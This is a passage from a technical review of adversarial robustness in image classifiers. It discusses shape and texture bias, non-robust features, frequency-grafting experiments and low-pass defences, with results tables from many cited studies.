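| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.507 | 0.548 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 0.53 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Adversarial, ε = 3 | 0.69 | 0.492 | 0.498 |
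| Adversarial, ε = 5 | 0.74 | 0.429 | 0.503 |

The shape score rises at every step. At the largest budget, however, the network is less sensitive to both shape and texture than the standard network, and its sensitivity to shape has fallen more. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not increase the use of either cue.

The exceptions are at the smallest budgets, where sensitivity to shape rose to 0.665 at ε = 0.05 and to 0.602 for a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255. These gains may not be reliable. Sensitivity to shape goes from 0.665 to 0.507 to 0.570 over the first three budgets, and with only one network per budget, chance differences between training runs could be that large. Sensitivity to texture is steadier and was below the standard network's 0.568 in all 12 adversarially trained networks.

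Part of the decline is a loss of overall accuracy. Gavrikov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 classified 62.83% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, about a sixth fewer than the standard network's 75.80%. At the same ε, Kim and colleagues measured a loss of about an eighth in sensitivity to each cue, which is not unusually large compared with the loss of overall accuracy.

They justify the new benchmark partly by showing that it gives the result they expected for each training method. For adversarial training they expected no change in preference, so finding no change on this benchmark can't also count as independent evidence that they were right.

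However, a test with a different design supports them. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another object, such as an elephant, in a second. Both images contain the same patches, so a network has to use the arrangement of the patches to tell the images apart. It gets credit only if it recognises both objects, and guessing among the nine categories would achieve that less than 2% of the time.

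The networks' shape scores on the cue-conflict test rose with the budget for adversarial training, but Doshi and colleagues found no effect on the anagram test. Other kinds of training make a large difference to the anagram score. A vision transformer with ordinary supervised training recognised both images in 23.61% of pairs, while one trained to match images with text recognised both in 77.78%, although the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet.

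This is consistent with the shuffling results. Damaging an image's layout can disrupt an adversarially trained network more than a standard one, even if the adversarially trained network is no better at using an intact layout.

### Filled shapes and thin outlines

If adversarial training weakens the response to shape more than the response to texture, as the new benchmark suggests, the ratio by itself can't explain why the shape score rises so much. The two tests must also contain different kinds of shape or texture. Results from other tests suggest that one difference is whether a shape consists of filled areas or thin lines. The table compares standard ResNet-50 networks with ones trained adversarially at an ℓ2 budget of 3.

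| Test images | Form of the shape | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white photographs (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen) | Filled areas | 16.96% | 53.89% |
| Silhouettes (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen) | Filled areas | 3.95% | 22.30% |
| Silhouettes (Gavrikov and colleagues) | Filled areas | 48.12% | 60.62% |
| Edge drawings (Gavrikov and colleagues) | Thin lines | 23.75% | 25.62% |
| Sketches (Gavrikov and colleagues) | Mostly lines | 61.25% | 59.38% |
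| Contours (Kim and colleagues, sensitivity) | Thin lines | 0.563 | 0.492 |

Adversarial training helps networks recognize filled shapes but helps little or not at all with line drawings. The transformer in the study by Gavrikov and colleagues also fits this pattern, as its accuracy rose from 61.88% to 63.75% on silhouettes and fell from 37.50% to 31.87% on edge drawings. GoogLeNet fits less well, because it improved on silhouettes but its accuracy on black-and-white photographs hardly changed, from 43.48% to 44.55%.

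One simple explanation for the difference is spatial frequency. A silhouette is a large dark area that remains visible after heavy blurring, while a thin white line on black fades into the background. Adversarially trained networks depend more on low frequencies, so we would expect adversarial training to improve recognition of the silhouette but not of the line, even though both contain the object's outline.

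Gavrikov and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the cue-conflict results. They argue that shapes can't exist without low frequencies, whereas textures contain high ones, so a network that stops using high frequencies will follow the shape. They note that cue-conflict images have nearly the same power spectrum as ordinary photographs, so both kinds of evidence are available. The argument works for the fine textures in many of these images, but not for textures in general. Given the thin-line results, "coarse layout" also seems to describe what the networks use better than "shape" does.

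Zhang and Zhu mapped the pixels that most affect a network's output and found that adversarially trained networks are sensitive mainly along objects' contours. They caution that the difference from standard networks may depend on the kind of attack used in training. A network trained against small spatial distortions, instead of changes to pixel values, was about as easy as a standard network to fool with an ordinary attack.

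### Removing one cue at a time

Images in which shape and texture conflict show which cue a network prefers, but in ordinary photographs the two usually agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore measured how much accuracy a network loses when they remove only one cue. They altered 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories in four ways. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of pieces disrupts an object's global shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the form of its parts. A bilateral filter reduces texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving strong edges. Converting to greyscale removes colour.

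| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its original accuracy when much of the texture is removed from images, but only 28% when local shape is removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this dependence wrongly appeared as a texture bias in the cue-conflict test. Better training reduces the dependence, even with the same architecture.

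The comparison between 80% and 28% isn't quite fair, because the alterations differ in strength. By the respective measures of texture and shape, the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid leaves about 18% of its shape. A filter that removed four-fifths of the texture might hurt the network's performance much more. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to shape.

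The filter is also a better test of fine detail than of texture. Burgert and colleagues measure texture by local variation in brightness and by high-frequency energy. A giraffe's patches have strong edges, so a bilateral filter would preserve them, and the network could still recognise the giraffe from its texture. The safest reading of the 80% figure is that a standard ResNet-50 doesn't need faint surface detail to recognise most of these photographs. That is still a problem for the patch model, in which a standard network learns almost only the faint evidence.

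Results differ for other kinds of images. Reducing texture lowered networks' accuracy much more on satellite and aerial photographs, where many classes are types of ground cover, than on ordinary photographs. Removing colour was especially harmful on several sets of medical images. The main comparison doesn't include an adversarially trained network, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training makes networks depend less on fine texture.

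### When texture wins by quantity

One of Burgert and colleagues' objections to the cue-conflict test has a direct counterpart in the theory. Style transfer puts the texture in the background as well as on the object. A convolutional network adds up local evidence from the whole image, so the texture class gets a larger total than it would in an ordinary photograph. In their view, the network may classify by texture because the image contains more of it, not because the network has a built-in preference for it.

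Density is also why weak features outweigh strong ones in the patch model. Suppose a cue-conflict image has 196 patches, all of which contain the texture, while the object's outline crosses 40. Even if an outline patch counts four times as much as a texture patch, the totals are 160 for the shape and 196 for the texture. This flaw in the test therefore also illustrates how, in the theory, a network that sums over patches can rely on evidence that is less informative in each patch but present in more of them.

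In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the shape of a silhouette and left the background white, so an elephant-skin cat had elephant skin only inside its outline. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced, as we would expect if the amount of texture matters. But a silhouette on plain white also has a clearer outline than a style-transfer image, which could reduce the bias too. They warn that these images don't separate shape from texture cleanly.

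The parallel with Li and Li's theory is incomplete in two ways. First, their density assumption explains what a network learns from its training images, whereas style transfer adds texture only to the test images. Second, the standard network in their simulation barely learns the robust feature, so it would classify images by the non-robust feature even if that feature appeared in only one patch. A real network that changes its answer when the texture covers less of the image must also have learned a good deal about shape.

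Second, the texture in a cue-conflict image is easy to see. An attacker who could change each pixel by up to 4/255 couldn't erase the elephant skin on the cat. The images therefore show the effect of density, but their textures lack the faintness that makes a feature non-robust in the theory.

### Whether non-robust features are textures

The best evidence that texture drives networks' decisions on unaltered photographs comes from Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*. They fed a network pictures of pure textures, such as grids or stripes, and recorded which object classes it chose. They then assigned a texture to each ImageNet photograph and compared accuracy on photographs with and without the usual texture for their class. The difference was as large as 66%. They also found that over 90% of "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that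 networks confidently misclassify, had an unusual texture for their class.

Some of this difference follows from the method. Hoak and colleagues assign a texture by finding the texture pictures whose predicted classes best match the network's predictions for the photograph. If the network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, the method tends to assign it a honeycomb-like texture, whatever caused the mistake. People chose the same texture as the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the assignments reflect something visible. But the 66% figure probably overstates how much the textures themselves change the network's predictions.

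Heavy reliance on texture in standard networks wouldn't show that texture is non-robust. If textures as a class were non-robust features, adversarial training should nearly eliminate the response to them, but the ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 still had a texture sensitivity of 0.503, compared with 0.568 for the standard network. The textures in that benchmark, such as a strawberry's seeds or a cheetah's spots, are strong, distinctive patterns that a network can evidently keep using under attack.

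Adversarial training does not cause a general loss of texture detectors inside the networks either. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen compared the image regions where each channel (the output of one filter) responds with regions that people had labelled as objects, parts, textures or colours. Adversarially trained GoogLeNet had 34% more texture detectors and 102% more colour detectors than the standard version, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. They also switched off channels one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers on the cue-conflict images changed. In the standard AlexNet, texture detectors mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, they mattered about equally for both, so a detector for a simple pattern can help a network recognise a shape.

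Many textures are robust, so non-robust features cannot be equated with textures in general. These results are all compatible with the narrower claim that faint and fine textures are among the non-robust features, but none of the experiments tests it directly. A direct test would need an attack that changes only an object's surface pattern, and would measure how large the perturbation budget must be before the network classifies the object by its new texture.

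Adversarial training strengthens networks' use of shape only relative to texture. When shape and texture conflict, adversarially trained networks choose shape far more often, on every architecture in these comparisons. They also recognise silhouettes better, but they show no general improvement on line drawings and none on anagrams. The test of the patch model's fifth prediction is whether the response to non-robust features falls. The model also predicts that a network will rely more on its robust features as a result. If those robust features correspond to anything in these images, they correspond to large, high-contrast areas and bold patterns, including some textures, rather than to shape as a whole.

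## Moving fine detail from one image to another

In the patch model, a non-robust feature has the same effect in any patch of any image. Suppose we replace the 15 non-robust patches of one input from Li and Li's simulation (the host) with those of an input from the other class (the donor). A standard network with the filter weights used earlier (A = 0.05, B = 1) then gives the donor's class a score of 5 and the host's class about 0.0003, so it predicts the donor's class every time. If the non-robust features of photographs are fine detail, moving the fine detail of one photograph into another should also make a standard network predict the donor's class.

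Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, tried moving fine detail between ImageNet images, starting from photographs that a network misclassifies without any attack. They found almost no transfer and concluded that fine detail influences a network only when it lines up with the rest of the image it came from.

### Sorting images by which network gets them right

Zhang and colleagues ran two ResNet-50 networks on the 50,000 unaltered images in ImageNet's validation set. One had standard training and the other adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1. They sorted the images by which network was right:

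| Set | Standard network | Adversarially trained network | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.57% |

In their interpretation, the standard network succeeds on the Spurious Set by using non-robust features. On the Jammed Set, non-robust features pull it towards a wrong class, while the adversarially trained network is less sensitive to them. They call these misleading features natural jammers. The patch model has no natural jammers because its non-robust feature always indicates the correct class. Across 17 adversarially trained networks with five architectures, the Jammed Set made up 3.1% to 5.3% of the images.

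They then low-pass filtered the images. With a cutoff of 30 cycles, the standard network's accuracy on the Spurious Set fell from 100% to 23.7%. With a cutoff of 50, its accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the Jammed Set and fell from 100% to 85.1% on the Common Set. The first filter is much stronger, since it keeps about 6% of the gratings and the second keeps about 16%.

### What two standard networks would show

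The first figure starts at 100% and the second at 0% because of how Zhang and colleagues sorted the images, so any alteration that changes some of the network's answers can only lower the first and raise the second. A fair comparison would also sort the images with two standard networks that differ only in their random starting weights, then filter the resulting sets in the same way. *Natural Jammers* doesn't include this comparison, but other researchers have measured how often such networks disagree.

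Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained two ResNet-50s that differed only in their starting weights. Exactly one was right on 8.5% of ImageNet images. If those images split equally between the networks, each is the only one to be right on about 4.25%, almost the same as the 4.28% in the Jammed Set. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, found a similar rate. A retrained network gave a different answer on 5.9% of the images that the original had classified correctly, which is about 4.5% of all images.

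A network can be less accurate than another and still be the only one of the two to be right on some images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with heavy dropout, which switches off random units during training. It was about two points less accurate than their main network, but by our arithmetic it alone was right on about 4.3% of images. So the size of the Jammed Set is not evidence of misleading features, even though the adversarially trained network is almost six points less accurate than the standard one, which might lead us to expect a smaller share. The Spurious Set is more than twice as large as random variation would produce, so it probably does reflect evidence that adversarial training discards.

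Disagreements between networks also tend to fall on the same images. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared 13 variants of ResNet-18 and found that every variant learned 48.2% of ImageNet images and every variant got another 14.3% wrong. All the differences between the networks were on the remaining 37.5%. Sorting by disagreement therefore selects images of intermediate difficulty, on which a small change in the scores can change the answer.

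This could explain much of the filtering result. The standard network's average confidence in its answers was 52% on the Jammed Set and 66% on the Spurious Set, so many of its mistakes were probably close calls. Blurring an image that the network only narrowly got wrong will sometimes put the correct class first, whether or not the fine detail was misleading. The recovery to 31.8% supports the theory of natural jammers only if it exceeds the recovery on images sorted with two standard networks, which nobody has measured.

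The drop on the Spurious Set is even less surprising. Adversarially trained networks depend on low frequencies, so they will often misclassify images that can't be recognized from low frequencies alone. The result suggests that the standard network uses higher frequencies on these images, but those could just as easily come from sharp outlines as from noise-like detail.

### Small crops

Zhang and colleagues also cropped the images slightly and enlarged them back to full size. After a 2% crop, which removes about two pixels from each side, 738 of the 2,140 images were no longer in the Jammed Set and 873 new ones were. With an 8% crop, the overlap between the old and new sets (the images in both, divided by the images in either) was only 0.35, but the new set still had 2,291 images. They call this the "Substitution Paradox" and argue that small changes move non-robustness from one image to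 another without reducing it.

A simpler explanation is that a crop randomly changes how the networks classify many borderline images. The Spurious Set had 2,862 more images than the Jammed Set before the 2% crop and 2,904 more afterwards. This difference is the gap in accuracy between the two networks, which the crop hardly changed. If the networks also disagree about as often after the crop, both sets must keep roughly their original sizes, even if the images in them change. We would expect the same result with two standard networks.

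Larger crops, up to a twofold enlargement, raised accuracy on the Jammed Set and lowered it on the Spurious Set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many misleading cues lie near the edges of the image. They also saw the recovery when they painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it. Painting leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so in this case the recovery can't come from a change in how coarse and fine detail align inside the frame.

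In any case, sensitivity to crops doesn't show that a feature is non-robust. In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, Wang and Horne (2020) trained networks on the "robust" CIFAR-10 dataset of Ilyas and colleagues and tested them on images with small shifts and rotations. These networks did worse than ones trained on the original images, even with architectures designed to cope with rotation.

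### The graft

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the frequencies below 50 cycles from a Common Set image (the host) with those above 50 cycles from a Jammed Set image (the donor), which they call frequency grafting. They then checked whether the standard network gave the hybrid the same wrong class it had given the donor. This happened for 0.17% of random pairs, averaged over five pairings. Most of these matches may be coincidence, since with 1,000 classes about 0.1% of random hosts would already belong to that class.

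This is strong evidence against the simplest reading of the patch model, in which fine detail largely determines a standard network's answer, so adding it to a host image should nearly always make the network choose the detail's class. It is weaker evidence that fine detail loses its effect when moved to another image, because the hosts' classifications were hard to change. Both networks had classified every host correctly, and the standard network recognised 85.1% of such images from their low frequencies alone.

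A graft can fail to change the network's answer even when the fine detail has the same effect in both images. Suppose the low frequencies of a donor give the correct class a score of 10 and a wrong class 9.8, and the fine detail adds 0.5 to the wrong class. The network gets the donor wrong, and filtering out the fine detail corrects it. Now suppose the low frequencies of a host give its own class a score of 15 and the donor's wrong class 5. Adding the donor's fine detail raises that 5 to 5.5, so the network's answer stays the same. Measuring the change in the score, instead of counting changed answers, would separate this case from a real loss of influence.

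The choice of donors is also a problem. Zhang and colleagues grafted only from the Jammed Set, but removing the fine detail corrected the network's answer for less than a third of that set, so for most donors there is no evidence that fine detail caused the mistake. The Spurious Set would have supplied better donors, since its fine detail appears to help identify the correct class.

The hard cutoff also adds faint ripples beside every sharp edge. The ripples in the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of an intact image cancel, but in a hybrid they come from different edges and remain. As a control, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt each donor from its own two parts, and the network's prediction stayed the same 99.9% of the time. But adding the two parts of one image gives back the original, so this control doesn't test the effect of the ripples. A gradual cutoff, or a graft between two images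 of the same class, would be a better check.

### Grafts that do carry a class

An earlier experiment with the same kind of hybrid gave a very different result. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, combined the low frequencies of one CIFAR-10 image with the high frequencies of an image from another class. They varied the cutoff between the two to find where a network was equally likely to predict either class. For a standard ResNet-18 on greyscale images, this cutoff was 0.528 of the highest frequency, or about 8.4 cycles per image. With a lower cutoff, the network predicted the class of the high-frequency image more often.

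*Natural Jammers* used a cutoff at about 0.45 of the highest frequency, where the CIFAR-10 network would favour the donor's class over the host's. Many differences between the experiments could contribute to this. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, its networks are unusually dependent on high frequencies, and 8.4 cycles per image is much coarser than 50. The CIFAR-10 donors also contributed evidence for their true class, not for a mistake, and the hosts were not chosen for being easy to recognise. Still, the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that natural high frequencies can carry a class into a new image.

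*Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* similarly reports that, after ordinary training, a network's internal values for hybrid images reflected differences in their high-frequency content but not their low-frequency content.

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues also found that networks trained for robustness switched to the low-frequency image at a lower cutoff than standard networks did. The patch model predicts this direction of change if its non-robust features are high frequencies. But both classes competed across a range of cutoffs, whereas in the model a standard network hardly uses the robust feature.

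### Why an optimised pattern can do more

An adversarial perturbation can make a network predict almost any class, but the grafted fine detail hardly ever did, and not because it was too small. *LFAA* (2023), which tried grafting the high frequencies of a bull mastiff photograph onto other images as an attack, treats an image's high frequencies as a small perturbation. But by the rough 1/f² arithmetic used earlier, the content of a grey ImageNet photograph above 50 cycles has an ℓ2 length of about 23, while the usual limit for an attack is 3.

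A perturbation much fainter than an image's natural fine detail can change a class's score far more because of its direction. There are about 42,000 gratings above the cutoff. If the natural detail, which has length 23, were spread evenly over them and unrelated to the direction that most raises the score, its component in that direction would have a length of only about 23/√42,000, or 0.11. An attacker can put a whole perturbation of length 3 in that direction. If the network responds linearly, the perturbation then changes the score about 27 times as much as the natural detail does. Natural detail does have some relation to the class, so this comparison exaggerates the difference.

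Some optimised patterns can change how a network classifies many different images. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) created a single pattern that made a ResNet-152 classify about 70% of ImageNet images as sea lions, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. They also compared a VGG-19 network's class scores for an image, a perturbation and the two combined. With a universal pattern, the combined scores followed the pattern's scores, and the image acted like noise. With a perturbation made for one image, the combined scores followed the image's scores more closely, and the perturbation alone produced little recognisable evidence for the target class. They conclude that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its own image.

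In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this dependence on ten broad ImageNet classes by shifting perturbations relative to their images. After a shift of more than eight pixels, perturbations made for a single image worked no better than chance (10%), while universal ones often still worked.

Park and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with both single-image and universal perturbations. Networks trained on images with single-image perturbations reached up to 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 23.2% for universal ones. When each perturbation was optimised for 16 images at once, accuracy was 34.3%. Networks therefore learned the least about the classes from the patterns that were easiest to move between images.

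A perturbation can contain a lot of evidence about a class and still stop working when it is moved by a few pixels, so a failed graft doesn't show that the fine detail is uninformative. This sensitivity to position is a problem for the patch model. In that model, a non-robust feature works in any patch, so the most predictive patterns should also be the easiest to move.

The universal patterns also looked different. When their contrast was increased, they showed shapes like the heads of dogs, cats and birds, and the pieces that looked most like the target class were the most effective on their own. So a small perturbation can contain parts of meaningful objects.

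### Features that respond to parts of larger patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features respond to. For example, a robust feature might respond to a whole dog, and a non-robust feature to the texture of its nose, which looks meaningless alone but helps predict the class. They call these features entangled. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset unrelated to the visible object.

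To test this, they trained classifiers on relabelled adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested them on "robust" images. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the classifiers should do no better than guessing.

However, a classifier might have learned some robust features, because a perturbation towards a new class can slightly change those too. Springer and colleagues therefore also used the harsher relabelling, which makes robust features point to the wrong class. If there were no entanglement, accuracy should then fall below chance. The table gives the range of results for "robust" images made with budgets from 1/16 to 1. ImageNet-9 is a set of small ImageNet images in nine animal classes.

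| Dataset | Relabelling | Accuracy, ordinary test images | Accuracy, "robust" images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 46.8% | 21.4% to 23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Harsher | 21.9% | 11.1% to 14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9 | Random | 49.2% | 24.3% to 31.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | Harsher | 38.3% | 21.8% to 24.4% | 11.1% |

The ImageNet-9 results are fairly convincing because, even with the harsher labels, the classifier was correct about twice as often as chance on images that should contain only robust evidence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the harsher labels was barely above chance, so robust features learned by accident could explain much of the result with random labels. The classifiers also did far worse on "robust" images than on ordinary ones, so some non-robust features may be unrelated to robust ones, or the two may overlap only partially.

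The test also assumes that the "robust" images contain no separate non-robust evidence. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on such images, non-robust features reappeared. Entanglement could explain this, but so could non-robust evidence left in the images. That leftover evidence could also produce the same accuracy in this test.

Springer and colleagues found another sign of overlap when they attacked CIFAR-10 networks and tested the altered images on standard networks with other architectures. Attacks aimed at a chosen class transferred much better when the attacked network had been adversarially trained with a small budget, about 1/16, than when it had no adversarial training. The attack budget was 2, four times the usual value, so the perturbations could change fairly robust patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) likewise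 argues that perturbations contain features people can recognise, and that they alter parts of the image people use to classify it.

### What entanglement changes in the patch model

Li and Li make the robust feature u and the non-robust feature v orthogonal and put them in different patches. Because the features are orthogonal, a network that has learned only v gives every class a score of zero, apart from noise, on an image that contains only u, so it can only guess. Springer and colleagues' classifiers did better than guessing.

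Suppose instead that v overlaps with u by 0.3, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means identical. The simulation uses α = 2, so a filter for v responds to a robust patch with 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This adds about 0.07 to the score of the correct class and nothing to the other. The non-robust patches add far more, 5 points, but 0.07 is enough to identify the class when nothing else is present. Such overlap would also help explain why standard networks recognised many of the "robust" images in Li and Li's own experiment.

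Adversarial training would then also weaken the network's response to u, an effect missing from the original model. A network that ignores v completely can respond to u only through the part of u at right angles to v. It keeps 95% of its response to u when the overlap is 0.3, and 71% when the overlap is 0.7.

Placing both features in the same patch causes a more serious problem. In the model, standard training favors v because v appears in many more patches than u. If v is a small part of u, like the texture of a dog's nose, it appears only where u does, unless the same texture also covers other parts of the image, as fur can. If v appeared in only one patch in the simulation, it would contribute 1³ = 1, compared with 2³ = 8 for u, and standard training would learn the robust feature first.

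## Making networks rely on low frequencies and measuring robustness

If non-robust features were simply high frequencies, removing the fine detail from every image would be an easy defence against adversarial examples, because it would leave the network with only robust evidence. The patch model's sixth prediction, that robust and non-robust features are separable, implies that this should work. Researchers have tried it on the images a network classifies, on the images it learns from, and inside the network.

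### Compressing and filtering the input

JPEG compression was an early candidate defence because it stores fine detail less precisely than coarse content. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reported that compressing images before classification could "dramatically reduce" the effects of attacks. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats raised accuracy under two simple gradient attacks. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tested JPEG alongside other transformations. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the network but not the defence.

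*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then broke these defences. Compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the compressed image unchanged, and the gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. The paper's attack ran the real compression when classifying the image, but computed the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. Attacks adapted to each transformation reduced accuracy to 0%, even for the strongest defence and the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

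Yin and colleagues argue that we should expect such defences to fail. Their heat maps show that a standard network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who can't use fine detail should easily find errors at other frequencies. The heat maps are fairly weak support for this, given the size of the waves. The broken JPEG defence doesn't settle the question either, since the attack may have found fine patterns that survive compression.

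A low-pass filter does protect against other kinds of damage. Yin and colleagues put a filter that kept a 15×15 square of the 32×32 frequencies in front of a CIFAR-10 network, then tested it on images with noise, blur, fog and other common corruptions. The filtered network averaged 83.0% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for a standard network and 81.0% for an adversarially trained one. If robustness to attacks came from the same source as robustness to these corruptions, the filtered network should also have rivalled the adversarially trained one under attack.

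In recent tests, low-pass filtering made a vision-language model somewhat more robust. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, tested CLIP, a network that classifies images by matching them with text, against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with a budget of 4/255. On six sets of everyday photographs, CLIP's accuracy under attack was 0% without a defence, 30.8% with low-pass filtering and about 65% after adversarial fine-tuning. On sets that require fine distinctions, such as breeds of pet or models of car, accuracy with filtering was only 8.2%.

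Even these figures may overstate how well filtering works. Nie and colleagues' defence, which uses a filtered copy of the image to correct the original, is sometimes more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones (66.3% versus 63.0% on one set of scenes). An effective attack on the whole defended system shouldn't raise accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged. The attacks were therefore probably aimed at CLIP without the defence.

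Low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed a perturbation budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. So an attacker can still disturb CLIP's coarse evidence, but needs a budget about eight times as large.

Blur remains popular as part of larger defences. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces each image to a few brightness levels and then blurs it. With two levels, blurring raised accuracy on unaltered images from 27.52% to 89.25%, and accuracy under the strongest attack that ignored the defence from 27.79% to 80.21%. The paper also tests attacks that take the defence into account, but these can easily be so weak that surviving them is little evidence of robustness. When the attack reduced the brightness levels at every step, the accuracy of an undefended network under attack rose from 0.39% to 91.61%.

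### Networks that never learned fine detail

Filtering the training images is a cleaner test. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks on images filtered to keep only the lowest quarter of their frequencies. They attacked these networks on unfiltered images, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

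| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, low-pass images | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 81.98% | 51.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 74.95% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard, low-pass images | 67.94% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 54.18% | 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 60.48% | 0.0% |
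| Tiny ImageNet | Standard, low-pass images | 55.76% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 46.64% | 23.33% |

Low-pass training made the network rely on low frequencies, as intended. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 91.45% on filtered test images and 92.03% on complete ones, so it hardly used the higher frequencies even when the images contained them. Most of the attacks' energy was now inside the square of low frequencies that the network had been trained on.

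This is the most direct test of the claim that non-robust features are high frequencies, and the claim fails it. If the claim were true, the low-pass network should have kept most of its 92% accuracy under attack, or at least come close to the adversarially trained network's 51.69%. The low frequencies of these images evidently also contain many non-robust features.

Adversarial training also changes what a network learns within the low frequencies. When Huang and colleagues kept only an 8 × 8 square of frequencies in the test images, the adversarially trained network classified 57.82% of the images correctly, the low-pass network 45.29%, and the standard network 17.93%.

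### Adding a low-frequency preference to adversarial training

A preference for low frequencies might still help a network that also trains against attacks. Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, built smoothing into the network for this reason, treating adversarial weakness as a high-frequency phenomenon. Bu, Huang and Cui, in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, offer a more informative version, because they varied the strength of the preference. Their module splits a layer's output into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, and recombines them as

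α · (low-frequency part) + (1 − α) · (high-frequency part).

The network normally learns α for each channel, within a range from 0.5 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.42% to 49.26%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.13% to 82.90%. A larger network gained less than half a point under attack. Bu and colleagues also fixed α at different values and tested the ResNet-18 with a 20-step attack:

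| Weight α on low frequencies | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.01% | 53.19% |
| 0.5 | 81.86% | 53.91% |
| 1 | 82.27% | 54.16% |
| Learned | 81.87% | 54.75% |

At α = 0.5 the module weights the low- and high-frequency parts equally, so it returns the original signal at half strength. Switching from this setting to low frequencies alone gained 0.25 points, and learning the weights gained 0.84.

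The scores in this table match those of the module combined with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training. TRADES alone reached 52.53% under the same attack. If the comparison is valid, more than half of the module's gain appears even when it does no filtering.

Later layers can partly undo a change in α by adjusting their own weights, so changing α may underestimate the effect of frequency. Lowering the filter's cutoff from half of the frequency range to an eighth had a larger effect. It raised accuracy under attack from 52.34% to 55.34% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two points. The benefit is real but small compared with that of adversarial training itself.

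### Networks trained to resemble mouse and monkey brains

The strongest earlier evidence that low frequencies cause robustness comes from networks trained to classify images while imitating recordings from an animal's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. Li and colleagues, who also made the hybrid CIFAR-10 images, studied a mouse version and a monkey version. The mouse version is trained to respond similarly to images that produce similar activity in the mouse's brain. The monkey version is trained to predict the recorded responses.

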